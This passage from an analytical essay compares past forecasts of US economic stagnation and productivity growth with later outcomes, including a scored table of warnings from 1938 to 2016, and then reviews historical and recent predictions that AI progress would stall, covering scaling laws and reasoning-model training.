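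Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, disputed the pessimism about invention. His main argument was that science and technology advance each other. Telescopes and microscopes made new discoveries possible, and those discoveries led to new techniques. Cheap computing and gene sequencing gave researchers far better tools than any earlier generation had. This is a good reason to doubt that inventors would run out of ideas, but Mokyr gave no growth rate or date to test. Gordon, for his part, had not predicted that invention would stop, and had called that prediction a trap. Mokyr has since won a Nobel prize and, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, worries less about AI than about the institutions around it.

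Valerie Ramey, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed that growth was slow but rejected Summers's explanation. Unemployment was 3.5 percent in December 2019, the lowest the United States had ever recorded without a military draft, and below the 4.4 percent that CBO considered normal. Gross investment was 17.6 percent of output, compared with an average of 16.6 percent from 1947 to 1973 and less than 10 percent when Hansen gave his address. But TFP growth averaged 0.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, low enough to account for the whole slowdown in labour productivity since the post-war decades.

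Ramey called this a technological lull. Major technologies arrive rarely and at irregular intervals, so an economy that depends on them will have long periods of slow growth, which need not be permanent. She added that a new wave of innovation might already have begun without anyone noticing. Her evidence is very strong against the kind of stagnation Hansen described, with idle workers and little investment. It is less decisive against Summers, who could reply that the economy had reached full employment only with very low interest rates and a sizeable deficit. Ramey also did not say how long the lull would last, which makes her account almost as hard to refute as a prediction of stagnation with no stated length.

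### Full employment at higher interest rates

Summers's warning already looked doubtful in 2019. The Federal Reserve's rate was about equal to inflation, so the real rate was roughly zero. If the natural rate had still been minus 2 or minus 3 percent, a real rate of zero should have caused high unemployment, but it did not. In Summers's favour, inflation had stayed slightly below the 2 percent target for most of the decade, which suggests demand was not especially strong.

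In 2015 The Independent pointed out that if governments followed Summers's advice and he was wrong, inflation should jump and policymakers would have to tighten. The US government borrowed and spent on an enormous scale during the pandemic, and inflation then rose above 9 percent in June 2022. This was an imperfect test of his advice, because supply chain disruptions and higher energy costs also raised prices. Summers himself had warned in early 2021 that the stimulus was too large, so he thought there was a limit to how much governments could safely spend.

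The tightening that followed is better evidence. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent by the summer of 2023, and inflation fell to between 3 and 4 percent. That made the real rate about 2 percent, 4 or 5 points above the natural rate Summers had supposed. A gap that large should have caused a severe slump, but unemployment stayed below 4 percent until early 2024. Both New York Fed estimates of the natural rate have also risen since 2019, when even the lower one was positive.

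Interest rates have not returned to their old lows since. Khurana (2026) reports in *What Low Interest Rates Hath Wrought* that in September 2026 the Federal Reserve was due to discuss its first rate increase in three years. The stronger form of the 2013 warning, that no feasible interest rate could bring full employment, has failed.

### Who changed their minds

Summers held to his thesis for years, saying in 2017 that it was even truer than before. *As recently as 2022, most monetary economists expected interest rates to remain* (2023) quotes him and the economist Jason Furman writing in 2020 that "real interest rates are expected to remain negative". By 2023 he had changed his mind, and Obstfeld quotes him as guessing that "we'll not return to the era of secular stagnation".

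Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, had helped build the case for persistently low rates and was slower than Summers to abandon it. He titled a 2023 article "Secular Stagnation is Not Over". But their positions were closer than that title suggests. Bloomberg's *Summers, Blanchard Spar Over Long-Run Level of Interest Rates* (2023) reported that when they debated in March 2023, both thought rates were unlikely to return to the near-zero levels of the years before the pandemic.

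The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff had doubted secular stagnation throughout. Rogoff (2024) wondered whether economists had "greatly overblown" it and invented explanations for low interest rates after the fact. By August 2026 he was saying he had been right, according to the Hoover Institution's *Real Interest Rates And Fiscal Prudence* (2026).

The forces that were supposed to keep rates low are still in place, as Singh points out in *Larry Summers isn't worried about secular stagnation anymore*, and this remains a puzzle for both sides. Americans are no younger, and fertility has not recovered. One possible explanation is that lenders expect much faster growth, as Stephen Miran, a former chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, has argued. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) casts doubt on this, since real rates and growth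 have not moved together closely in the past. That weak link also raises doubts about the estimate by Eggertsson and colleagues that slower productivity growth caused 1.9 points of the fall in rates. Wren-Lewis (2026), in *Understanding long term interest rates movements over the austerity period and today*, observes that the natural rate seems to have varied a lot historically. Summers and Blanchard had good explanations for why it was low, but those explanations made them too confident that it would stay low.

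### How deficits complicate the score

Government borrowing may also help explain the puzzle, which would partly vindicate Summers. He had recommended larger deficits to raise the natural rate, so a defender can fairly say that Washington took his advice and it worked. CBO expects a federal deficit of $1.853 trillion in fiscal 2026, nearly 6 percent of output, which is very large for an economy not in recession. Eggertsson and colleagues estimate that rising government debt had already added 2.11 percentage points to the real rate between 1970 and 2015. Without that increase in debt, the natural rate in their model would have been close to minus 4 percent.

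Borrowing since the pandemic probably isn't enough to explain the rise in the natural rate of interest. A common rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of debt relative to output raises interest rates by 0.02 to 0.03 points. Federal debt in public hands rose from about 80 percent of output in 2019 to about 100 percent in 2025, which would add 0.4 to 0.6 points. Moving the natural rate from minus 2 percent to above zero takes more than 2 points. But the rule covers only the lasting effect of the debt, and a large deficit also adds to demand in the year the government runs it.

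The first years after Summers's speech are a cleaner test because the government was borrowing less. The federal deficit fell from about 4 percent of output in 2013 to about 2.5 percent in 2015, and unemployment still dropped from about 7 percent to 5. Private demand was therefore recovering at an interest rate of zero, which the Federal Reserve could set. A milder form of Summers's warning, that full employment now takes larger deficits or lower interest rates than it used to, is unresolved. Like Hansen's claim about the 1950s, it depends on how the economy would have done with a smaller deficit, which has not been tested since the pandemic.

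### The output that never came back

Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, measured growth between quarters with identical unemployment rates, so that slumps and recoveries would not distort the result. American output grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1970 to 2006 but by only 1.4 percent from 2006 to 2016. Output in 2016 was about 10 percent below what even 2.5 percent annual growth would have produced, close to the shortfall Summers had described in 2014. Unemployment had returned to its 2006 level, so the economy could no longer make up the missing output by putting the unemployed back to work.

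Output has not returned to that path. To close a 10 percent gap in ten years, it would have to grow about 1 percentage point a year faster than the old trend. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, according to Ramey's figures, and CBO projects 1.8 percent for the coming decade. Faster productivity growth in the 2020s has at most narrowed the gap.

Summers blamed part of the loss on hysteresis, the lasting damage from lost skills and cancelled investment. In a 2012 article with the economist Brad DeLong, he argued that high unemployment weakens people's attachment to the job market. In earlier work on Europe, Summers and Blanchard had suggested that hysteresis can also arise when people who still have jobs negotiate wages for themselves, at a level that keeps the unemployed out of work.

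As a rough estimate, suppose cancelled projects keep investment below normal by 3 percent of output for five years. The capital stock then ends up smaller than normal by 15 percent of a year's output. If capital is normally worth three years' output, that is a loss of 5 percent. With a weight of one third for capital in production, this lowers output by about 1.7 percent, which is serious but only about a sixth of the total shortfall.

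The damage to workers seems to have faded. Ramey reports that by 2019 the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs was only a little below its peak of the late 1990s. Many of those who had given up looking for work by 2014 must have come back once firms were hiring again.

Much of the remaining shortfall has causes older than the recession. Productivity growth had slowed by about 2004, but forecasters in 2007 had not fully noticed, so the path they expected was probably too high. Gordon attributes half of the slowdown in output growth to productivity. The baby boomers would also have retired with or without a crisis. Hysteresis therefore explains some of the shortfall, but probably a minor part. Nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the older causes, since a long slump might also have slowed productivity growth by discouraging research and new firms.

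Unemployment rose above 14 percent in April 2020, early in the pandemic, much higher than after the 2008 crisis. Yet within about four years output was back on the path CBO had projected before the pandemic. A deep recession does not have to cause a lasting loss of output if it is short. This fits the idea that long unemployment causes the lasting loss, although banks also stayed intact in the pandemic, unlike in 2008.

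### Gordon's forecast and the bet he expects to lose

Gordon's 1.4 percent forecast has one year left. By early 2012, the crisis had left output per head 8 or 9 percent below his forecast path, so output per head had to grow about 2 percent a year until 2027 to catch up. It has grown somewhat more slowly. The forecast seemed gloomy in 2012 but will probably prove slightly too high, largely because of a recession it was never meant to cover.

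Gordon was right about productivity for most of the 2010s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year in that decade. Gordon used a lower figure, 1.1 percent, and in 2020 he bet the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the weakness would continue. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

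In March 2025 Gordon told Marketplace (2025) that AI was "not going to be a revolution". About a year later, according to Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*, he said he was "clearly going to lose" the bet because productivity growth had averaged more than 2 percent a year. He also expected AI to transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar jobs within five years. With average growth of 2 percent over the first six years, he would still win if growth fell below about 1.5 percent for the rest of the decade, roughly its rate in the 2010s, but he conceded because he no longer expects such a slowdown.

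His longer forecast also looks too low. If output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and has grown by 2 percent a year since then, it would have to slow to about 0.75 percent a year until 2040 to bring the average down to his 1.2 percent. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that professional forecasters raised their ten-year outlook for productivity growth from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026.

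It is too early to say that technical progress has sped up. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a measure of total factor productivity that excludes gains from firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent. One year of a noisy series proves little, but if the gap persisted, Gordon could lose his bet and still have been right that invention was adding less to growth than it once did.

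## Why the warnings failed and which ones came true

The table lists ten warnings from 1938 to 2016, with the conditions and time horizons their authors gave at the time. Nine are about the American economy. The other is the British economist Roy Harrod's 1948 warning, reported by Backhouse and Boianovsky, that Britain would face stagnation again "sooner or later".

| Warning | Claim | Condition | Horizon | Verdict |
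|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, 1938 | Private investment too weak for full employment | No public programme to support demand | None | Failed on investment, unresolved on the need for a larger government |
| Samuelson, 1943 | The worst unemployment any economy had faced | War over within six months, then hasty demobilisation | The start of peace | Cannot be scored, because the condition did not hold |
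| Hagen, 1945 | 8.1 million unemployed in early 1946 | Stable prices, planned spending cuts | To mid-1947 | Failed |
| Harrod, 1948 | Stagnation would return to Britain | None | None | Cannot be scored |
| Steindl, 1952 | The growing power of large firms would hold back demand and growth | None | None | Wrong for twenty years, unresolved after that |
| Krugman, 1990 | Productivity growth would stay slow | None | Roughly the 1990s | Right for five years, then failed |
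| Official projections, about 1990 | Output growth of 2.3 percent a year | None | Ten to fifteen years | Failed |
| Gordon, 2012 | Growth in output per head of 1.4 percent a year | Leaves out the financial crisis | 2007 to 2027 | Largely right, slightly too high so far |
| Summers, 2013 | No feasible interest rate would bring healthy full employment | No large increase in deficits | None | Strong form failed, milder form unresolved |
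| Gordon, 2016 | Growth in output per hour of 1.2 percent a year | None | 2015 to 2040 | Looks too low, with fourteen years left |

Only Hagen's forecast, Krugman's and the official projections failed outright. That is a better record than the reputation of stagnation warnings suggests, but still not a good one. The six warnings about weak demand did worse than the four about slow growth in supply. None of the six came true as stated, and four of them gave no time horizon, so their verdicts are not clear-cut. Governments and central banks can do something about weak demand within a year or two. They have no comparable way to raise productivity, so a correct forecast of slow productivity growth is more likely to stay correct.

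### Five causes of failure

Hansen mistook a long slump for a trend. Earlier in the 1930s, according to Backhouse and Boianovsky, he had attributed the depth of the Depression to large monetary and technological shocks that happened to strike together. On that view the economy should have recovered as the shocks faded. He turned to population and the frontier as explanations only later. By the late 1950s critics blamed the whole doctrine on some economists' habit of treating any problem that lasts for a while as permanent. Their example from the 1950s was the dollar shortage, the difficulty other countries had in earning enough dollars to buy American goods. The criticism is fair, but it is much easier to make afterwards, because a ten-year slump looks very much like a permanent one while it is going on.

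In his 1990 forecast, Krugman missed information technology, which was already in use and by then produced about half of the growth in output per hour. The mistake was easy to make because economists didn't work out that share until later.

Hansen's population figures were wrong because demographers had misread the low birth rates of the 1930s. One article from 1930 predicted that the country would "certainly not have more than 185,000,000 people" in 2000. Razib, in *Population projections 50 years into the future are fantasy*, compares this with the actual figure of about 280 million. Giving a range did not help much. In 1945 and 1946 the Census Bureau published seven projections for 1970, from 152 million to 177 million, and by 1959 the population had nearly reached the highest of them. Even the highest projection underestimated births by 18 percent for 1945–49 and 27 percent for 1950–54.

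The demographer Campbell explained in *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States* that forecasters had gone wrong by extending annual birth rates, which depend heavily on when women have children as well as on how many they have. If couples delay so that ten years' worth of births are spread over eleven, the annual rate falls by 9 percent even though nobody has fewer children, and it jumps when the couples catch up. Many women had postponed marriage and children during the Depression and the war, then started families afterwards. Campbell and his colleagues therefore asked wives how many children they expected, and projected an average of about three per mother and a population of 312 million in 2000. This was too high because birth rates fell again in the 1960s. Their method was better, but they too had assumed that the families of their own day would stay typical.

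A warning can also fail because a government acts on it. In 1961 Samuelson used secular stagnation to explain a decade of sluggish growth and rising unemployment, and argued that balancing the budget was sometimes a mistake. The Kennedy administration responded to the problem with its "New Economics", which used tax and spending policy to keep demand up. The expansion lasted 106 months, and Fogel notes that unemployment was down to 3.5 percent by 1969. This should hardly count against Samuelson, since the government had more or less taken his advice. But the Vietnam War was also raising spending and taking young men out of the job market, so the low unemployment does not prove that he was right.

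Some people explained the failed forecasts for 1946 in the same way, saying that fear of a slump had led the government to cut taxes too far and drop price controls too soon. Sapir replied that economists had far less influence than that. A more basic fault was that Hagen's model had no equation for private investment. Correcting his investment figure alone would have raised his output forecast by about $14 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total error.

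The forecast failed mainly because consumers spent $21.5 billion more than Hagen expected, and his own equation explains only about $6 billion of that as a response to higher output. The missing investment equation mattered less because the government cut spending faster than he expected, which offset almost all of the error in investment. Leaving out investment did more to distort people's view of the years after 1946, when postponed purchases could no longer sustain the economy alone.

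Sapir thought forecasters should publish ranges instead of single figures, but he saw a drawback. With a margin of $10 billion either way on output, the two ends of the range differed by 5 or 6 million jobs, and a government would want quite different policies for each.

### How little ten years of growth can show

Forecasters who avoid all of these mistakes still have very little data to work with. Suppose an economy's growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points a year, and each year is independent of the last. The standard error of a ten-year average, which measures how far the average typically falls from the true trend, is

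2.5 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

An observer who judges whether trend growth is 1 percent or 2 percent by checking whether a decade's average was above or below 1.5 percent will be wrong about one time in four. Reducing the error rate to one in twenty would take nearly 70 years of data, and few trends last that long. Comparing two decades is even harder because both averages are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than a real fall from 2 percent to 1 percent.

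Actual productivity growth varies less than in this example. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, tested whether chance could explain the American slowdown after 2004. Output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. The gap was 2.9 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. That ratio implies that annual growth had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 percentage points, about half the figure in the example. With that much variation, the observer above would be wrong about one time in ten.

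So a large break in productivity does show up within about a dozen years. The test is a little weaker than it looks, because people chose 2004 as the dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the gap in any series look bigger, and because the period before it was unusually good. But productivity also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries. One worldwide cause could have slowed them all, so they don't count as 28 independent confirmations, but they do make a statistical fluke in the American figures much less plausible.

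### Whether a slow decade predicts another

Establishing that growth has slowed does not settle whether it will stay slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took American data from 1948 to 2016 and compared average growth in each ten-year period with growth in the ten years before it. For output per hour, the line that fitted best was

growth in the next decade = 1.95 + 0.086 × growth in the last decade

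This equation predicts 2.0 percent growth after a poor decade of 1 percent and 2.2 percent after an excellent decade of 3 percent. Past growth accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in later growth. The share was 2.3 percent for total factor productivity (TFP) and 3 percent for a version of TFP that allows for how hard firms work their staff and equipment. None of the three relationships was statistically significant. They concluded, "Historical stagnation does not justify forward-looking pessimism."

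That is a little stronger than their evidence. They had 50 observations, but the ten-year periods overlap, so the data cover fewer than seven separate decades between 1948 and 2016. When they grouped the data by decade to allow for this, the standard error on the 0.086 was 0.284. The true figure could plausibly be anything from about −0.5 to 0.6, and at 0.6 a slow decade would be a fairly useful warning of another. The long slowdown after 1973 also lasted two decades, so someone who extrapolated in the early 1980s did well. The study shows that extrapolation is unreliable around turning points, which are what people most want to forecast.

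It gives no support to predictions of a boom either. The equation always points back towards about 2 percent, close to the post-war average.

The 2020s are a new test of the 2019 equation, which predicts growth of 2.1 percent a year for the decade, based on growth of about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. After a pandemic swing that was probably mostly a quirk of measurement, productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson (2026). The Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast from 1.8 percent to 1.5 percent in 2017 after a run of weak years, but the old forecast now looks closer. This is only one unfinished decade, but growth has so far moved in the direction the regression suggests.

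Brynjolfsson and colleagues recommend looking at particular technologies instead of extrapolating from past growth. In one of their examples, self-driving vehicles reduce the number of professional drivers in the US from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. The economy could then produce the same output with 120 million private-sector workers instead of 122 million, which would raise output per worker by 1.7 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This is a sensible way to estimate the size of a gain, but the ten years are an assumption, and the timing in technology-based forecasts tends to be wrong.

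### Output that never returns to its old path

The best evidence for the pessimists comes from the economists Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena. Their 2008 paper, *Growth Dynamics*, used data from rich, poor and formerly communist countries and found no significant rebound in output after financial crises, though countries did make up part of the loss after civil wars. Textbooks, by contrast, usually treat a recession as a temporary dip below the trend, followed by faster growth that makes up the loss.

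*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) reports that in the earlier study's 190 countries, lasting losses averaged 5 percent of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, and 10 percent after a banking crisis. The paper also found, using newer data for 1974 to 2012, permanent losses after every type of recession, including those that began with a small mistake in domestic policy.

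Predictions that an economy will not return to its old path after a banking crisis are usually right. A country that loses 10 percent of its output and then resumes growing at 2 percent a year, for example, reaches each level of income about five years later than it would have. But most of the famous warnings made a different claim. Hansen expected high unemployment to persist, and Summers thought full employment might be out of reach at any feasible interest rate. Typically, people find work again and growth resumes from a lower level of output.

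Outcomes also varied widely around the average. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 went back to their old growth rates but did not make up the lost output. Turkey eventually returned to its earlier path after its 2000 crisis, and Mexico rose above its earlier path after 1994. Japan after 1990 and Thailand after 1997 kept falling further below theirs.

Part of the measured loss may never have existed. Cerra and Saxena also found strong evidence that people were too optimistic about growth before financial crises. If a boom was unsustainable, a trend line drawn through it will be too high, and the economy will seem to have lost output it could not have gone on producing. This is a problem for estimates of the American loss after 2008, because productivity had already slowed by then. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* describes the lasting damage as "much less than I feared" but much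 bigger than zero.

### Forecasts of acceleration that failed

Simon Kuznets, who won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth, used to encourage his students to expect growth to beat economists' forecasts. Fogel recalls him saying that economists in 1850 thought the progress of the previous decade had been too great to continue, and that economists at the end of the nineteenth century thought the same about the previous half-century. Kuznets said that science fiction writers had come closer, but that even they had been too pessimistic.

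The economist Arnold Kling opened a 2005 essay on the inventor Ray Kurzweil with this anecdote. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil had argued that economists were wrong to project growth in a straight line when technology improves exponentially. He wrote that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, that recessions would probably be shallow and short, and that the underlying growth rate would double about every decade. He also thought share prices should triple.

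*Kurzweilomics* (Kling, 2005) turned the argument into figures that anyone could check. If output per worker had grown by 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. An average income of $35,000 in 2005 would become more than $250,000 by 2025. Kling hoped this would happen but was not comfortable letting the government borrow as if it would.

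That prediction was much further off than any of the stagnation warnings about productivity. Output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than a fifth of the predicted 7 percent. Since mid-2022 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, which is considered strong. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), finds that total output grew by more than 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, during the housing boom that preceded the deepest recession since the 1930s, and 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic.

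Kurzweil was broadly right about computers. Nordhaus (2015) calculates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012. The mistake was to assume the economy would speed up with them. In Nordhaus's simplest example, an economy produces only information and handicrafts, and productivity rises quickly only in information. If people readily replace handicrafts with information as it gets cheaper, information takes a growing share of spending and total growth accelerates. If they don't, most spending ends up on handicrafts and total growth slows to the pace of handicrafts. His tests on American data suggested that no great acceleration was near.

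In a 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed but argued that the statistics leave out the value of free online services. He uses one estimate of more than $1 trillion a year for social media alone, which is well above the figure Fernald used. Spread over fifteen years, that amount would still have added only around 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

Forecasts of acceleration can also seem to be confirmed too early. FAI fitted a simple textbook model to American growth since late 2020 and found that a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5 percent would be well within the normal range, but one at 10 percent would not. These limits are rough because the sample was short and began during the recovery from the pandemic. But an optimist who took one quarter of 5 percent growth as confirmation would repeat the pessimists' mistake of reading too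 much into a few figures.

### Which forecasts people remember

In Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias*, the economist Bryan Caplan cites Fogel's history of failed warnings as persuasive evidence that economists, like the public, are too gloomy. Besides the warnings about the American economy, Fogel's history includes predictions that population growth would outrun the food supply and that Asia's fast growth could not last.

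But Fogel gathered these cases after he knew how they had turned out, and people remember some forecasts more easily than others. Suppose economists make 100 gloomy forecasts and 40 come true. Half of the 60 failures become famous, because a prediction of disaster just before a boom makes a good story, but only a tenth of the successes do, because a correct prediction of somewhat slower growth is dull. Later readers will know of 30 failures and 4 successes and conclude that pessimists are wrong 88 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

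Something like this seems to have happened with the forecasts for 1946. Hagen's became notorious, but about half of the thirty or so forecasts that Woytinsky counted had pointed towards inflation. Productivity growth halved after 1973 and Japan's boom ended for good after 1990, but no forecaster became as famous for predicting either slowdown as Hansen is for being wrong.

Fogel's article also includes forecasts that proved too optimistic. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists made a game of guessing when income per head in the Soviet Union would overtake that of the United States. Fogel had forecast that China would be buying 45 million cars a year by 2025, and by 2004 he suspected this was too low. Chinese sales in 2025 were well below 45 million.

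Official projections give a fairer sample because agencies publish them on a schedule, not only when they are worried. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections from 1970, 1973, 1976 and 2001 were too high, and only those from around 1990 were too low. Five cases are not many, and the three from the 1970s all missed the same slowdown, but they give no sign that economists' routine forecasts tend to be too pessimistic.

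Modest forecasts are perhaps the easiest to forget. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and computing pioneer, predicted that computers would contribute to "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity", as Nordhaus recounts. More than sixty years later, that is still a fair description of what happened. Simon is much better known for predicting that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can.

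## Predictions that AI progress would stall, from 1966 to 2026

While Simon was forecasting machines that could do any human job, official reviews of AI research were bleak. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) told the US government that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

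ALPAC was right about the near term, and its doubts remained justified for decades. The US Air Force was using rough machine translations from Russian by about 1970, but machines did not translate ordinary text fluently until neural networks replaced earlier methods around 2016. By withdrawing funding, the government also made the forecast more likely to come true, so the delay does not show how fast a well-funded field would have progressed.

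In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict on most AI research in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. One of his main objections was the combinatorial explosion. Programs of the time solved puzzles by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences and a twenty-step problem has 100 billion billion. A program could do well on a toy problem and fail on a slightly longer one. The British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

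AI recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written down after interviewing specialists. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, and by the early 1990s many AI companies had closed or moved into other work. Some AI researchers had seen the danger, including Drew McDermott, who warned at a panel in 1984 that inflated expectations could end in a disaster he called an "AI Winter".

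### What the early sceptics got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early critique of AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Fifty years later, Muehlhauser judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most of those methods represented knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed that way. Readers who took him literally would have ruled out today's AI systems.

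In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested more cautiously that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. In this computer, groups of components would perform each function together, and no single component would have a simple job. Neural networks, which consist of many simple linked units whose connections change during training, fit that description well, although they run on fairly conventional chips. Shannon was also right to expect no spectacular results from simulating nerve cells within a decade or two.

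In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funders treated the result as if it applied to all neural networks, and funding for research on them dwindled to almost nothing. The proofs were correct, but networks with more layers, which are the basis of modern AI, do not have the same limits.

### What the optimists expected

The optimists predicted dates less accurately than the sceptics. Muehlhauser traced many of the optimists' predictions to their original sources, including several by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who thought that a capable enough machine would design better ones and set off an "explosion" of progress.

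| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain in about 13 to 30 years | Nothing of the kind by 1989 |
| 1962 | Good | Explosive progress in science by machines in 1978 | No |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Still unsolved thirty years later |
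| 1970 | Good | A machine far cleverer than any person by about 1994, give or take ten years | No |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date by sixteen years. Simon was right that a computer would become the best chess player, but it took four times as long as he expected. Researchers had hoped that a program good enough to win at chess would reveal the principles of intelligence in general, but the methods of the computer that won were of little use for anything else.

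Some of the famous quotations are less reliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant full human-level intelligence, though the prediction was still badly wrong about 1980.

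Not every researcher shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. Most early papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than optimists to write one down. The record of failed optimism about AI may therefore be selective in the same way as the record of failed stagnation warnings.

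### Why scaling has diminishing returns

Recent arguments about a plateau are mostly about scaling. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's average prediction error is its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, provided they also enlarge the model and its data in suitable proportions. The relation was roughly

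loss = constant × (computing power)^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. Each equal percentage reduction in loss therefore requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. The first people to measure scaling had already found these diminishing returns, and companies kept progress going by spending far more on each new generation of models.

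Someone who predicts that scaling will hit a "wall" could mean that spending will stop growing fast enough, that loss will stop falling as scaling laws predict, or that loss will keep falling without making the models more useful. A developer can get past some of these obstacles by scaling something other than pretraining.

### Three claims of a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that a lower prediction error was not the same as understanding. He expected reliable AI to need a combination of neural networks and the explicit symbols used in older programs. He attached no date or test score to the claim.

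A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 86 percent, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5. Read as a forecast, Marcus's title was wrong. His underlying argument has held up better, because developers did need more than larger models trained on more text. Modern systems run programs and use proof checkers. Marcus can fairly call this a kind of hybrid, although a neural network still controls what is run.

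In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest AI companies were getting smaller gains from pretraining than they had hoped. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, most users found it only modestly better. The reports seem to have been right about pretraining at the time, but they were a poor guide to what AI could do next.

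By then developers were scaling a different kind of training, in which a model worked on problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks with tests. The model made many attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning first, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that this training had raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics exam from 16 to 71 percent without any more pretraining. Models trained this way also learned to reason for longer, so users could get better answers by paying for more computing when they asked a question.

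A reliable checker makes extra attempts very valuable. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent

Without a checker to pick out the correct attempt, somebody has to find it among more than ninety wrong ones that may look just as convincing.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. The improvement disappointed many people who had expected another leap. The New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" This was more a question than a forecast, but many readers took the release as a sign that progress was ending.

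In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published two weeks after the model's release, Greenblatt (2025) compared GPT-5 with the trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting eight hours by August 2025, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured GPT-5 at a little over two. Greenblatt agreed that the year had brought no very large jump.

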